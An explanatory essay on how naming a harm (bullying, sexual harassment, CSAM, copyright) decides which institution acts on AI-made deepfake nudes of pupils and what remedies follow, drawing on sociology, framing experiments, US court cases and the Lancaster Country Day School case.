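# How the choice of harm category shapes the response to new AI misuse

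## What a harm category is and what it decides

A harm category is a named class of wrong, such as fraud, bullying or harassment, to which institutions attach duties, tests and remedies. New technologies keep producing conduct that doesn't clearly fit any of these classes. When somebody sends millions of unwanted advertisements by email, posts a former partner's intimate photographs, or clones a stranger's voice to ask his mother for money, legislators, courts, schools and companies have to decide what kind of wrong it is. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has made these decisions more common. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied how people make them, mostly through older problems such as drunk driving and industrial disease. Psychologists have tested whether the wording alone changes what people want done about a problem.

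In an invented example, a fifteen-year-old boy copies a photograph of a classmate from her social media page. He runs it through a nudify app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and sends the result to six friends. The picture is a deepfake, a realistic image, video or recording of a real person made or altered with AI. Schools in several countries have had real cases like this since 2023. Even if nobody disputes the facts, what happens next in the United States depends heavily on what the adults decide to call what he did.

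| If adults treat it as | Who acts | What someone must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying | The school, under its code of conduct and state law | Harm to a fellow pupil, in many states repeated or likely to recur | Suspension, a change of class |
| Sexual harassment | The school's civil rights coordinator | Unwelcome sexual conduct grave enough to deny the girl equal schooling | Support for her, a formal investigation, sometimes damages from the school |
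| Child sexual abuse material | Police and prosecutors | A sexually explicit picture of an identifiable minor, knowingly made or sent | Juvenile or criminal court, seizure of phones |
| Copyright violation | The website that hosts the picture, once it has a notice | Ownership of the original photograph, and copying from it | Removal, possibly damages |
| Speech | A court, if the boy challenges his punishment | An exception to free speech protection, or disruption at school | The punishment stands or falls; the girl gets nothing |

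Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexually explicit imagery of minors; the term in older law is child pornography. If the girl were nineteen, that row of the table would not apply, and her lawyer would look instead to the rules on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). NCII is sexual or nude imagery, real or synthetic, made or shared without the consent of the person shown.

The table has a row for copyright, even though the girl's complaint isn't about intellectual property, because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 US statute shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but it doesn't cover copyright claims or federal criminal law. For years, then, a website had good reason to answer a copyright notice but could safely ignore a plea about humiliation. Congress didn't reduce this difference for intimate images until 2025, when it passed a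 law requiring platforms to remove them on request.

### The five things a category fixes

Based on the table, a harm category can be defined as a classification that determines who must act, who counts as the victim, what has to be proved, which remedies exist, and where officials count the incident.

The harm category can determine whether someone is legally required to act. A principal who hears of bullying has considerable discretion, but she may have almost none if she hears of CSAM, because state law makes teachers mandated reporters, who must report suspected child abuse. An online service that learns of apparent CSAM must likewise report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

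The choice of category also changes who counts as the victim. Under the bullying and harassment rules, it is the girl. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so if a friend took it, the friend is the injured party and the girl has no standing. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and the girl cannot call the case off if she comes to regret it. If the dispute is treated as one about speech, the boy's rights are at stake.

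A complaint that everyone agrees is serious can still fail if a required element can't be proved. Many definitions of bullying include repetition, and the boy sent the picture only once. Before an administrator can use the rule, she has to decide whether six friends each forwarding the picture counts as repetition.

Harm categories lead to remedies that differ in kind as well as in size. Suspending the boy does not remove the picture from anyone's phone, and a takedown notice does not address his behavior. Families who want the image removed need a different category from families who want an apology, and they may not know this when they first call.

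Finally, the category determines where a case is counted. A fake nude of a pupil is recorded in school logs and pupil surveys if it is treated as bullying, in police figures and clearinghouse reports if it is treated as CSAM, and in a platform's tally of pirated films and songs if it is reported through a copyright notice. Estimates of how common fake nudes are among schoolchildren therefore depend on which of these records a researcher uses.

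The same word can serve as a label, a legal element or a policy category, and much confusion comes from treating these uses as the same. A label is the word people use for an incident, such as "bullying", "child porn" or "a prank". A legal element is a fact that a party has to prove to win in court, such as that the picture shows an identifiable minor. A policy category is a heading in an institution's own rules, such as a school's code of conduct, a platform's reporting menu or an AI company's list of forbidden uses, and the institution can rewrite it without new legislation. The three often don't match. The federal child pornography offence requires sexually explicit conduct, which includes a lascivious display of the genitals but not every nude. A prosecution may therefore fail over a picture that people call child pornography and that a platform deletes under its ban on sexualised images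 of minors.

### Owners, grievances and boxes

Joseph Gusfield's *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981) uses drinking and driving to examine why one institution rather than another ends up handling a problem. He calls an institution or group's recognised authority to define a problem and act on it "ownership". Road deaths have many causes, including the design of cars and the lack of any other way home from a bar, but Americans came to see them as a problem of bad drivers, and therefore one for police and courts. Gusfield distinguished ownership from responsibility, both for causing a problem and for fixing it. The distinction is useful for the fake nude, where the app's developer may have done the most to cause the harm but the school owns the problem.

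Gusfield also described how the law publicly denounced the "killer drunk" while judges routinely dealt lightly with most of the drunk drivers who came before them. A severe category may therefore be severe mainly on paper. Moving fake nudes into a more serious class of crime to protect schoolchildren could have the same result, because prosecutors and judges may still be lenient when the accused is a fifteen-year-old boy.

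Institutions handle only the cases that reach them, and *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the process of reaching them into three steps. Naming is saying to oneself that an experience has been injurious. Blaming turns the injury into a grievance, which requires the injured person to hold somebody at fault and believe that something could be done about it. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever is responsible and asking for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if the other side refuses, offers less or stalls.

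Felstiner and colleagues used asbestosis as their example. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking that trouble for granted. Workers moved from naming the injury to blaming someone for it when they also came to think that the employer or the manufacturer had caused it. Felstiner and colleagues held that only a small fraction of injuries ever become disputes, and that most of the others drop out early, before any official hears about them. They suspected that naming might matter more than any later decision.

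The classmate's case fits the scheme well. As long as she does not know that the picture exists, she has what the three scholars call an unperceived injurious experience, like a sick worker who feels fine. When she finds out, the names available for what happened influence who gets blamed. Calling it "bullying" blames the boy, while calling it "sexual harassment" also brings in the school, which has duties of its own. A name that placed blame on the app's developer would open another claim, but a family that has never heard of such a name is unlikely to make that claim. Felstiner and colleagues concluded from their scheme that reforms such as cheaper courts and free lawyers chiefly help people who are already in a dispute, and may widen the gap between them and everyone else.

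A census of injuries depends on somebody's definition of injury, and litigation rates, like crime rates, are partly a product of the people who record them. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied working classifications, from the international list of diseases to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They treated such lists as infrastructure. Clerks use them every day and forget that anyone designed them, and the categories shape people's lives. Bowker and Star also studied the leftover category that most forms include. If a school's incident form has no entry for synthetic images, staff will record a fake nude as "other", and next year's review won't identify synthetic images as a problem.

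A harm category can also be widened. In *Beyond Case Studies*, the sociologist Joel Best (2015) sorted the ways in which people connect a new problem to an old one. The simplest is categorization, which treats the new case as another instance of a familiar problem, as prosecutors do when they choose a charge. Another is domain expansion, which widens the category itself. Best's example is child abuse. People already agree that it is bad, so a campaigner who can show that something harms children has an easier task in calling it child abuse than in arousing concern about an entirely new problem. In 1996, Congress widened the federal definition of child pornography to include pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears to take part in a sexual act. The law can therefore apply to some of the images produced by nudify apps, even though it predates them.

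This ease also makes people suspicious of expansion. Advocates can start with a definition that almost everyone supports and widen it later, and Best notes that opponents know this and warn that the first definition will lead to broader ones. A category can also shrink when people argue that some conduct never belonged in it. And a frame, meaning an account of what a problem is and who causes it, can be applied to a problem that everyone regards as separate, which Best calls frame extension. For example, calling a newly noticed practice a form of "discrimination" encourages an audience to apply what it already believes about the causes of discrimination and the remedies for it.

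The frame also determines who gets involved. Best observes that much the same advocates, officials and critics tend to reappear whenever a new drug arrives, each with a position ready, and he calls such a group a social problems cluster. Fake nudes probably attract different clusters depending on what they are called, with anti-bullying educators responding to one name, child-protection police to another and civil liberties lawyers to a third.

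### Does the word itself persuade?

A harm category could change the response to an incident in two ways. People who hear "abuse" might want a harsher response than people who hear "prank". The category might also determine which office handles the case, and so which powers and rules apply, regardless of how anyone there feels. Writers on framing often treat these effects as one, although the evidence for them differs greatly in quality.

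The best-known evidence that metaphors persuade comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on Addison, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the "beast" readers proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" readers. The rest mostly wanted social reform, such as better schools and less poverty. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced their answer, and nearly everyone else cited the statistics.

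Further experiments were run online. When reports differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", 71% of "beast" readers proposed enforcement, against 54% of "virus" readers. When readers instead chose one of four matters to investigate, 40% of the "beast" group picked the police or the prisons, against 22% of the "virus" group, so the metaphor seemed to affect which facts people looked for. It had no effect when it came in the last sentence of the report, or when people only supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral report (64% and 65%). Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this to mean that an early metaphor shapes how people read everything after it. If that holds for harm categories, whoever names an incident first has more influence over how others read it.

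Later work soon cast doubt on the finding. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, had reproduced the effect with a fixed list of policies to choose from. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tested that version more strictly. They added a neutral wording ("crime is a problem"), which the original studies had lacked. They also wrote a version of the report without its other bodily and military language, such as "defense systems have weakened", which could have been reinforcing the metaphor. In two of their four experiments, they asked people's opinions both before and after they read the report.

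They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four samples. They acknowledged that the first three, of about 250 people each, would probably have missed a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026 people. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the "beast" readers averaged 1.05, the "virus" readers 1.09 and the "problem" readers 1.10. Reading about crime at all apparently did move opinion. In the American experiment that measured opinion before and after the reading, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. This rise may not be due to the reading alone, because the question also changed. People first ranked measures for the country's ten largest cities and afterwards for Addison, a single town with soaring crime.

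Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the null result came from one item on the list. Both teams had counted neighborhood watch programs as enforcement. A small group of raters had classed them that way in 2011, but a new, larger group classed them as reform in 2014. When the programs were counted as reform and only people's first choices were used, the "beast" readers in Steen's largest experiment were 4.9 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement. A new experiment dropped the ambiguous option and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the "beast" readers and 53.4% of the "virus" readers.

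The second result is more convincing. The first relied on moving an answer from one column to the other after a null result. Independent evidence supported that change, but changes of this kind could make many failed hypotheses appear to succeed. Under the old coding, the two data sets combined had shown an effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The two-option test avoids this problem, but its effect is less than half the size of the one in 2011. The original paper had also described the metaphor's influence as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans, whereas in the two-option test the party gap was about 22 points and the metaphor's effect was under 8. FORRT's page on *Metaphors We Think With*, part of a public atlas of replications, lists *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016)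 as a successful replication of the original study.

A single word probably shifts some answers, by something like five to eight points, among people reading about an imaginary town in which they have no stake. None of these experiments tested a harm category or studied people with a case to decide. A school principal deciding a case knows the children involved, consults a lawyer and spends days on it. The word may move her less than it moves a paid survey-taker, or more if an angry parent keeps repeating it. So far, little evidence supports the argument that a new misuse needs a different name because the name will change how people feel.

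### Routing

Routing a report to a different category can change the outcome without changing how anyone feels about the material. A moderator may find a picture revolting and still close the report, because the test for her queue is whether the complainant owns the copyright. Researchers who reported AI-made nudes on X got them removed through the copyright form but not through the form for non-consensual nudity. Routing is also easier to study than persuasion, because researchers can submit the same material through two forms and compare the results without knowing the moderators' opinions.

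Persuasion can have the most effect while someone still has discretion, as when a parent decides whom to phone, a prosecutor decides which charge to file, or a legislator decides whether to expand a domain. After that, the category's deadlines and standard of proof apply, and changing someone's mind has less effect. A word that sways people only slightly could therefore have a large consequence if it reached someone making one of these decisions, though nobody in the metaphor experiments had such a choice to make.

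The routes can run at the same time. The school can suspend the boy while the police examine his phone, and if the girl took the original photograph herself, she can send a copyright notice the same afternoon. The routes conflict when one institution waits for another. If detectives ask the principal not to interview any pupils until the police have finished, the harassment investigation stalls and the girl stays in class with the six friends.

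## Cyberbullying as a school matter, a crime or a civil rights violation

The usual definition of bullying comes from Dan Olweus, a psychologist in Norway who began studying it among schoolchildren in the 1970s. He defined it as intentional, repeated aggression against someone with less power. By this definition, a fight between two evenly matched boys is not bullying, and neither is a single cruel remark. Cyberbullying is bullying by phone or computer.

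Two of these conditions, repetition and a power imbalance, are hard to apply online. A pupil can post a picture once and have the whole school see it, and he may be smaller and less popular than the person in it. *Student Bullying*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, reproduces a working definition from US agencies that loosens both conditions. The behavior need only have "the potential to be repeated", and power can come from popularity or "access to embarrassing information". State legislatures wrote their own definitions. In New Jersey a single incident can be bullying, while Nebraska requires an ongoing pattern. Without a shared definition, there is no agreed figure for how common cyberbullying is. In four federal surveys, the share of young people who had experienced it ranged from 1.8% to 16.2%, partly because the surveys asked about different things over different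 periods.

### What the category gives a bullied pupil

Congress has never passed a law against bullying, but all 50 states have. Most of the state laws require school districts to adopt a policy, and school staff then investigate and punish bullying under it. The National Academies' *Preventing Bullying Through Science, Policy, and Practice* (2016), a review by a US scientific advisory body, notes that most of the laws provided no money for the extra work.

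The category's main benefit is prevention. An analysis of 44 evaluations from several countries, which the Congressional Research Service summarized, found that school programs cut bullying by 20 to 23% and the number of victims by 17 to 20%, although American results were more mixed. There is less evidence on anti-bullying laws. In Iowa, reports of frequent bullying rose after a 2005 law, perhaps because pupils had become more willing to report it. They later fell, but not below their original level. Pupils in states whose laws had at least one feature recommended by the federal government had 24% lower odds of being bullied, and 20% lower odds of being cyberbullied, than pupils in states whose laws had none. States that pass better laws may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the laws were responsible.

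Calling the harm bullying does little to help an injured pupil in court. In many states, the anti-bullying law gives families no right to sue. The National Academies cite a review by Holben and Zirkel of 166 court decisions on bullying between 1992 and 2011, only six of which were based on an anti-bullying law. Judges made 742 rulings on individual claims in those cases. Of these rulings, 2% were conclusive wins for the pupil's side and 65% were conclusive wins for the defendants, who were mostly schools and their employees. The review leaves out cases that settled, and many of the state laws were new at the time, so families may have done somewhat better. Still, most families who went to court relied on another category, usually civil rights.

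Accused pupils and their parents sue schools too, often on free speech grounds. The law professor Douglas Abrams made this point at a workshop summarized in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Building Capacity to Reduce Bullying* (2014). He thought schools would usually win if they presented their evidence properly. But defending a lawsuit is expensive, and teachers may find it easier to ignore the bullying.

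### The prosecution of Lori Drew

The case that made cyberbullying a national issue in the United States involved an adult whom no school could discipline. Megan Meier was a thirteen-year-old in O'Fallon, Missouri, and Lori Drew was the mother of a former classmate. According to the indictment, as summarized in *United States of America v. Lori Drew* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2009), Drew and others created a MySpace profile in September 2006 for an invented sixteen-year-old boy, "Josh Evans". "Josh" flirted with Megan for several days. In October he told her that he no longer liked her and that the world would be better without her. Megan killed herself the same day.

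Missouri authorities concluded that nobody had broken a state law (Michels, 2008, *Prosecutors Bringing Charges Under Law Inspired by Megan Meier Suicide*, ABC News). Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace kept its servers, then charged Drew under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or by exceeding authorized access.

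Drew had not hacked anything in the ordinary sense, so the prosecutors relied on MySpace's terms of service, which let people use the site only if they agreed not to give false information, harass others, or post photographs without the subject's consent. A fake profile broke these rules, so the prosecutors argued that whoever used it was accessing MySpace's computers without authorization, which was a misdemeanor. To make it a felony, they had to prove that the access served a further wrong, and they chose intentional infliction of emotional distress, a ground for civil lawsuits over extreme or outrageous conduct.

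The jury acquitted Drew of the felonies in November 2008, convicted her of three misdemeanors and could not agree on a conspiracy charge. Judge George Wu threw out the misdemeanor convictions at her sentencing in July 2009 and published his reasons in August.

Wu accepted that a website's terms can define who has authorization to use it, but he objected to making every deliberate breach of those terms a crime. Ordinary people expect to be sued, at worst, for breaking a contract, and the Act did not warn them that they could be prosecuted. It also gave police and prosecutors no guidance on which breaches to pursue. The same theory would cover someone who lied about his height on a dating profile and a parent who messaged the neighbors about her daughter's Girl Scout cookies. It would also have covered Megan, who was thirteen on a site that required members to be at least fourteen. And because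 MySpace could rewrite its terms whenever it liked, the theory would in effect have let a private company decide what counted as a crime.

The hacking charge had only one element that concerned Megan's suffering, and the jury rejected it. The remaining offence would have been the same if "Josh" had been kind to her. Wu wrote in a footnote that after the acquittal the case was no longer about cyberbullying, if it ever had been. The wronged party was now MySpace, which had not complained to the authorities.

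Some lawyers thought the borrowed category was a good one. Before the trial, the attorney Nick Akerman wrote of the felony charge that the statute "neatly fits the facts of this crime", as quoted on the TeachPrivacy blog. Wu himself thought the felony's extra element made it less vague, so a felony conviction might have survived if the jury had believed that Drew set out to cause severe distress. But the prosecution also had a problem of proof, because the evidence about Drew was weaker than early news coverage had suggested. According to the Technology Liberation Front's *Lori Drew Acquitted in Megan Meier Case* (2009), an eighteen-year-old family friend admitted at trial that she had created the profile and written most of the messages.

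Before the verdict, Missouri's legislators amended the state's harassment law to cover electronic bullying and stalking. The change took effect on August 28, 2008, too late to apply to anything done in 2006. Michels reported that one of the first people charged was a 21-year-old woman accused of sending taunting text messages to a 17-year-old girl. The amendment is an example of what Best calls domain expansion, since legislators extended an existing offence to cover a new medium. Unlike the hacking law, harassment law at least concerns what one person does to another.

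A bill named after Megan, which Congress did not pass, would have gone further by making severe, repeated and hostile electronic harassment a felony punishable by up to two years in prison. The Technology Liberation Front objected that the bill's sponsors were merging three problems: children tormenting each other, adults tormenting children, and harassment among people of any age. Megan's case was of the second kind, but the bill covered all three.

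### A crime called cyberbullying

Albany County, New York, created a new offence of cyberbullying in 2010, with a maximum penalty of a year in jail and a $1,000 fine. A month after the law took effect, Marquan M., a sixteen-year-old at Cohoes High School, set up an anonymous Facebook page called "Cohoes Flame". He posted photographs of classmates and other teenagers with vulgar descriptions of their supposed sexual habits and partners. The police traced the page to him, and he admitted it was his. He pleaded guilty to one count but kept his right to challenge the law.

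New York's highest court struck the law down in July 2014. In *People v Marquan M*, Judge Graffeo (2014) wrote for the majority that the page was repulsive and harmful, and assumed that a state could ban cyberbullying of children if it defined the offence properly. But the county had outlawed any electronic communication meant to "harass, annoy, threaten, abuse, taunt" or humiliate another person, if it had "no legitimate private, personal, or public purpose". The law protected adults and companies as well as children. As worded, it could send someone to jail for a phone call meant to annoy another adult. A law that prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech is overbroad, and prosecutors can't use it against anyone, even a defendant whose conduct a narrower law could have banned.

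The county conceded that its law went too far and asked the court to keep only the ban on sending sexually explicit photographs, private sexual information or false sexual information to cause a child emotional harm. The majority refused because people reading the law could not have known that it was limited to those acts. Judge Smith dissented and thought that crossing out a few words would have been enough. They disagreed about how far judges may go in repairing a law, a dispute the county might have avoided by passing the narrow version in the first place.

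New York already had a more modest alternative in its Dignity for All Students Act, also from 2010, which relied on school policies, staff training and penalties such as suspension. Albany County passed its own law partly because the state had not dealt with electronic bullying. In 2012 the state extended the Act to messages sent from outside school that foreseeably risk substantial disruption inside it. A page like "Cohoes Flame" would probably now fall under the school's rules, although a suspension doesn't give the people on the page damages or a court order.

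### Does the word "bullying" protect the school?

Civil rights law offers some victims more than school discipline or a criminal charge does. Title IX, part of a 1972 US statute, forbids sex discrimination in schools and colleges that receive federal money, and sexual harassment can be a form of sex discrimination. These institutions must have a coordinator for such complaints and a published procedure for handling them. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), which concerned a fifth-grade girl harassed by a classmate, the Supreme Court held that a school district can owe damages when one pupil harasses another. The family must show that the harassment was severe, pervasive and objectively offensive, and that the school knew about it and was deliberately indifferent.

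Nan Stein (2005), a researcher at the Wellesley Centers for Women, argued that this liability explains why administrators like the word "bullying". No federal law prohibits bullying, so a school that uses the word avoids the legal tests for harassment, and the pupil may lose her chance of redress. Stein accepted the word for young children but thought that by sixth grade pupils should hear harassment, hazing and sexual violence called by those names. She returned to the argument (Stein, 2010) after two Massachusetts pupils, Phoebe Prince and Carl Walker-Hoover, killed themselves. In her view, their peers had sexually harassed them, the schools had known, and the families should have been able to hold the districts accountable in federal court.

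Stein's evidence about motives is her own experience of administrators, and she doesn't count how often they choose a word for this reason. The word alone also can't remove a legal duty. The U.S. Department of Education told schools this in an open letter, *Dear Colleague* (2010), sent that October just as Stein's second article was going to press. The label on an incident, whether bullying, hazing or teasing, "does not determine how a school is obligated to respond". Staff have to look at the conduct. If it is based on race, color, national origin, sex or disability and creates a hostile environment, the school must end it, deal with its effects and prevent it from happening again, even if its anti-bullying policy also covers the conduct.

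The department illustrated the rule with hypothetical cases based on real ones. In one, a girl new to a high school has a brief romance. After it ends, other pupils call her sexual names, spread rumors about her and send her threatening messages. A teacher and a coach notice but consider it the "hazing" that new pupils get, and the school tells her to work things out with the people responsible. The department concluded that the school had violated Title IX. It should have investigated, separated her from her harassers in the meantime and never required her to confront them. Punishing the harassers might not have been enough, because the school also has to repair the environment. The department also listed distributing sexually explicit pictures as an example of sexual harassment, which seems to include deepfake nudes.

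An official told Education Week (2010) that none of this was new law, and the letter did not make damages any easier to win. It described the standard that the U.S. Department of Education applies in its own enforcement, which holds a school responsible for harassment it knew about or reasonably should have known about. The department usually settles complaints by having the school agree to specific steps, such as training its staff. It later marked its copy of the letter as unreliable for some purposes because parts of the letter conflict with Title IX regulations from 2020.

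So Stein was wrong if she meant that a principal can avoid Title IX by choosing a milder word. Her point about families is stronger, because parents who hear only "bullying" may never learn that the school has a Title IX coordinator or that they can complain to a federal office.

Replacing "bullying" with "harassment" everywhere would create a different problem. Cornell and Limber (2015), in *Law and policy on the concept of bullying at school*, point out that many bullied children find school a hostile environment but have no civil rights claim, because the law protects only certain classes, such as racial minorities and pupils with disabilities. The abuse must be based on a protected trait such as race or sex, so a boy whose classmates torment him every day because he is poor or bad at sports generally has no federal harassment claim, however badly he suffers. For him, the school's bullying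 policy may be the only category available. Cornell and Limber suggest, in a passage the National Academies quote, that state laws name the groups most at risk and state explicitly that the ban protects every pupil. That would keep him covered without hiding the cases that are also civil rights violations.

### How New Jersey schools applied their law

The department told schools to look at conduct and ignore labels. New Jersey is a good place to study whether school staff do this. The state's 2011 law covers "harassment, intimidation and bullying", which schools call HIB, and explicitly includes acts motivated by gender. As written, the law is closer to federal harassment law than to Olweus's definition of bullying.

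| | Olweus's definition | Federal harassment rules in the 2010 letter | New Jersey's 2011 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Required | Not required | One incident can be enough |
| Intent to harm | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Unequal power | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Reason for the abuse | Any | Race, color, national origin, sex or disability | A listed trait, or "any other distinguishing characteristic" |
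| Effect on schooling | None required | Limits a pupil's ability to take part or benefit | Substantial disruption, or interference with other pupils' rights |

*Outside the brackets* (Lane, Shepherd and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 45 interviews with principals, vice principals and counselors at 42 middle schools, from the 2012–13 school year, the law's second year. The researchers used a survey of pupils to pick schools that varied in how much harassment they had and how helpful pupils found the adults.

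Administrators generally decided cases by asking two questions that were not in the statute: whether one child had more power than the other, and whether the hostility had gone only one way, between children with no real history together. If the answer was no, they called the incident "conflict" or "drama" and did not treat it as harassment, intimidation or bullying (HIB). One principal said, "They can't be bullying you if you accepted their friend request on Facebook." A counselor at another school said the law was made for a certain shy, studious girl, who was not being harassed, and contrasted her with pupils who could fight back.

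Girls did badly under these tests because of administrators' beliefs about them. Many thought that girls hold grudges, are always caught up in drama and want attention from boys, and each belief makes an incident look mutual. One vice principal described a girl spreading a story about another girl's sex life. The vice principal was unsure whether this was HIB, but the school treated it as a conflict because the two had ended up fighting. At a different school, the staff member handling HIB cases dismissed a girl's report that a boy had touched her sexually, partly because she liked him and "wants his attention".

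A counselor at the vice principal's school objected that a child who finally answers a repeated insult with one of her own has been provoked, but the school would count the exchange as equal. A test of mutual participation therefore penalizes victims for responding.

Harassment of girls also went uncounted as harassment, intimidation or bullying (HIB) for more bureaucratic reasons. One counselor said that calling a girl a "ho" would not count because sexual behavior was not a protected category, although the statute listed gender and left room for other traits. Another counselor's school classified a case of sexual harassment as HIB, but the superintendent overturned the decision. As the counselor remembered it, the superintendent said the case was both sexual harassment and HIB, "but don't call it HIB". Sexual harassment had a separate procedure, which the counselor had found harder to use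 since the new law took effect. Because of the superintendent's decision, the school handled a later case outside HIB from the start, and the boy in that case was now repeating the behavior.

These are administrators' accounts, and nobody checked them against what the pupils had done. The interviews were also about the state law, so they can't establish how many schools broke Title IX. Lane and colleagues found the same informal tests in cases involving boys, and they argue that stereotypes made the tests exclude girls more often. School records are compatible with this. In 62% of the schools, staff were more likely to recognize boys than girls as victims of HIB, and in 82% they were more likely to punish boys for it. But boys may have been involved in more of the incidents that the law covers.

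Stein had expected schools to hide harassment behind the word "bullying". In New Jersey, where bullying now required investigations and paperwork, administrators used milder words to keep cases out of that category too. Lane and colleagues attribute this mostly to stereotypes rather than fear of lawsuits, though the interviews don't clearly separate the two. Either way, the department's rule about labels depends on the people who apply it, and many of them seem to have decided what kind of incident they had before they considered the legal definition.

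Some of their improvised tests later became official. Under New Jersey case law, mutual or continuing conflict could fall outside HIB. New state rules also required districts to mention a possible power imbalance when they define bullying, which brought back Olweus's third condition after the legislature had left it out. Later decisions did accept sexual harassment as a basis for HIB when a case met the other criteria.

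### What pupils call it

Teenagers also use the word "drama". Marwick and boyd's study of American teenagers, *‘It’s just drama’*, defines it as a performance of conflict between people in front of an engaged audience, often on social media. Adults would call some of these quarrels bullying, but teenagers are more likely to call them and their online traces drama, as danah boyd explained when Boing Boing (2011) publicized an earlier version of the research. The word lets teenagers distance themselves from the adult category, which requires a bully and a victim.

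Marwick and boyd concluded that adults should offer help that doesn't depend on a teenager accepting either role. NetFamilyNews quotes them recommending programs about healthy relationships and digital citizenship instead of programs that begin with bullying. This makes sense for prevention and for pupils who would never report being bullied. It helps less when a girl plays down a serious situation to save face. An administrator who already sees girls' disputes as mutual can take her word and close the case. But under the 2010 letter, a school that knows about harassment has to act even if the pupil hasn't complained or called it discrimination.

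## Deepfake nudes made by schoolchildren

In November 2023 a boy at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, sent a fake nude to a chat room of other pupils, apparently by mistake. He and a friend, both 14, had been making such pictures of girls they knew and sharing them with each other on Discord, a messaging platform. Someone reported it to Safe2Say Something, the state's anonymous tip line for school safety. The tip reached the school, which did not call the police. According to prosecutors, the boys kept making pictures until May 2024.

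The police heard about it that month from parents. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse*, one mother described picking up her daughter from school and finding her in tears. She told the principal she would contact the police if the school didn't. Detectives found 347 pictures and videos of 60 people, 48 of them pupils at the school and all but one of them under 18. Scolforo's *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (2026) reports that the boys had taken the girls' faces from yearbooks, social media and video calls and merged them with sexual pictures of adults.

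The district attorney charged each boy with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children in December 2024. By then parents had filed a lawsuit, and the head of the school and the board president had resigned. In March 2026 the boys, now 16, admitted the 59 felony counts in juvenile court. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation* reports that the court ordered six months of probation, 60 hours of community service, no contact with the victims, and $12,000 towards the victims' counseling. The judge said adults would probably have been headed to state prison. If the boys stay out of trouble, the court can expunge the case after two years.

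A defense lawyer said the charges raised legal issues that another case would have to settle. She didn't name them, but one may be timing, since Pennsylvania's law defining explicit AI-generated images of minors as CSAM dates from late 2024, months after the boys had stopped.

Thirteen girls and 18 of their parents are suing the school in federal court over its response to the tip, and no trial has tested either side's account. According to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that staff did little more than interview the accused boy, who denied everything. They say staff examined no devices, questioned no other pupils and didn't warn the girls' parents. The school responds that the tip had already gone to law enforcement, because the state attorney general's office receives Safe2Say tips, according to WHP 580's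 *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026). The school says that this office could have investigated or alerted local police but chose not to, and that in December 2023 the school sent it the findings of its own inquiry.

### Sexual abuse that was not "child abuse"

When District Attorney Heather Adams announced the charges against the boys, she also said she would not charge anyone at the school. As mandated reporters, teachers in Pennsylvania must call ChildLine, the state's child abuse hotline. But the statute that creates this duty has its own definition of abuse, and her office said that "child-on-child harm is exempted" under that definition.

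Despite the exemption, staff had to report certain sexual offences listed in the statute even when a child committed them against another child. The list did not include the offence called "sexual abuse of children", which a later bill added, according to a summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Prosecutors could therefore charge the boys with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children over pictures that their teachers had no duty to report as child abuse. The criminal law addresses what an offender did, while the child protection law mainly aims to protect children whose parents or caregivers are harming them.

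Other states have a similar problem for a different reason. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, explains it in a 2025 policy brief on fake nudes in schools, *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Reporting laws usually count using a child to produce CSAM as sexual abuse. A girl whose classmate runs her photograph through a nudify app took no part in making the image, so teachers can't tell whether they have to report it.

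Adams urged legislators to amend the reporting law, and they produced two bills. The state senate unanimously passed Senate Bill 1050 in November 2025 (Downard, 2025, *Pa. bill closing 'gap' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*). The bill required mandated reporters to report AI-made CSAM even if a child had created it. At a hearing that month, the chief deputy attorney general for child protection called the bill "essential" (Government Technology, *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Consider AI Deepfake Reporting Bill*). House Bill 2474, which had much the same aim, passed the state house unanimously in May 2026.

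Governor Josh Shapiro signed House Bill 2474 into law in late October 2026. It contains provisions of Senate Bill 1050, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). Mandated reporters will have to tell ChildLine about all CSAM they become aware of, including material that a minor produced, and the state's human services department will forward the reports to law enforcement. The law takes effect 90 days after signing, in January 2027, so the exemption that protected the staff in Lancaster remains in effect until then.

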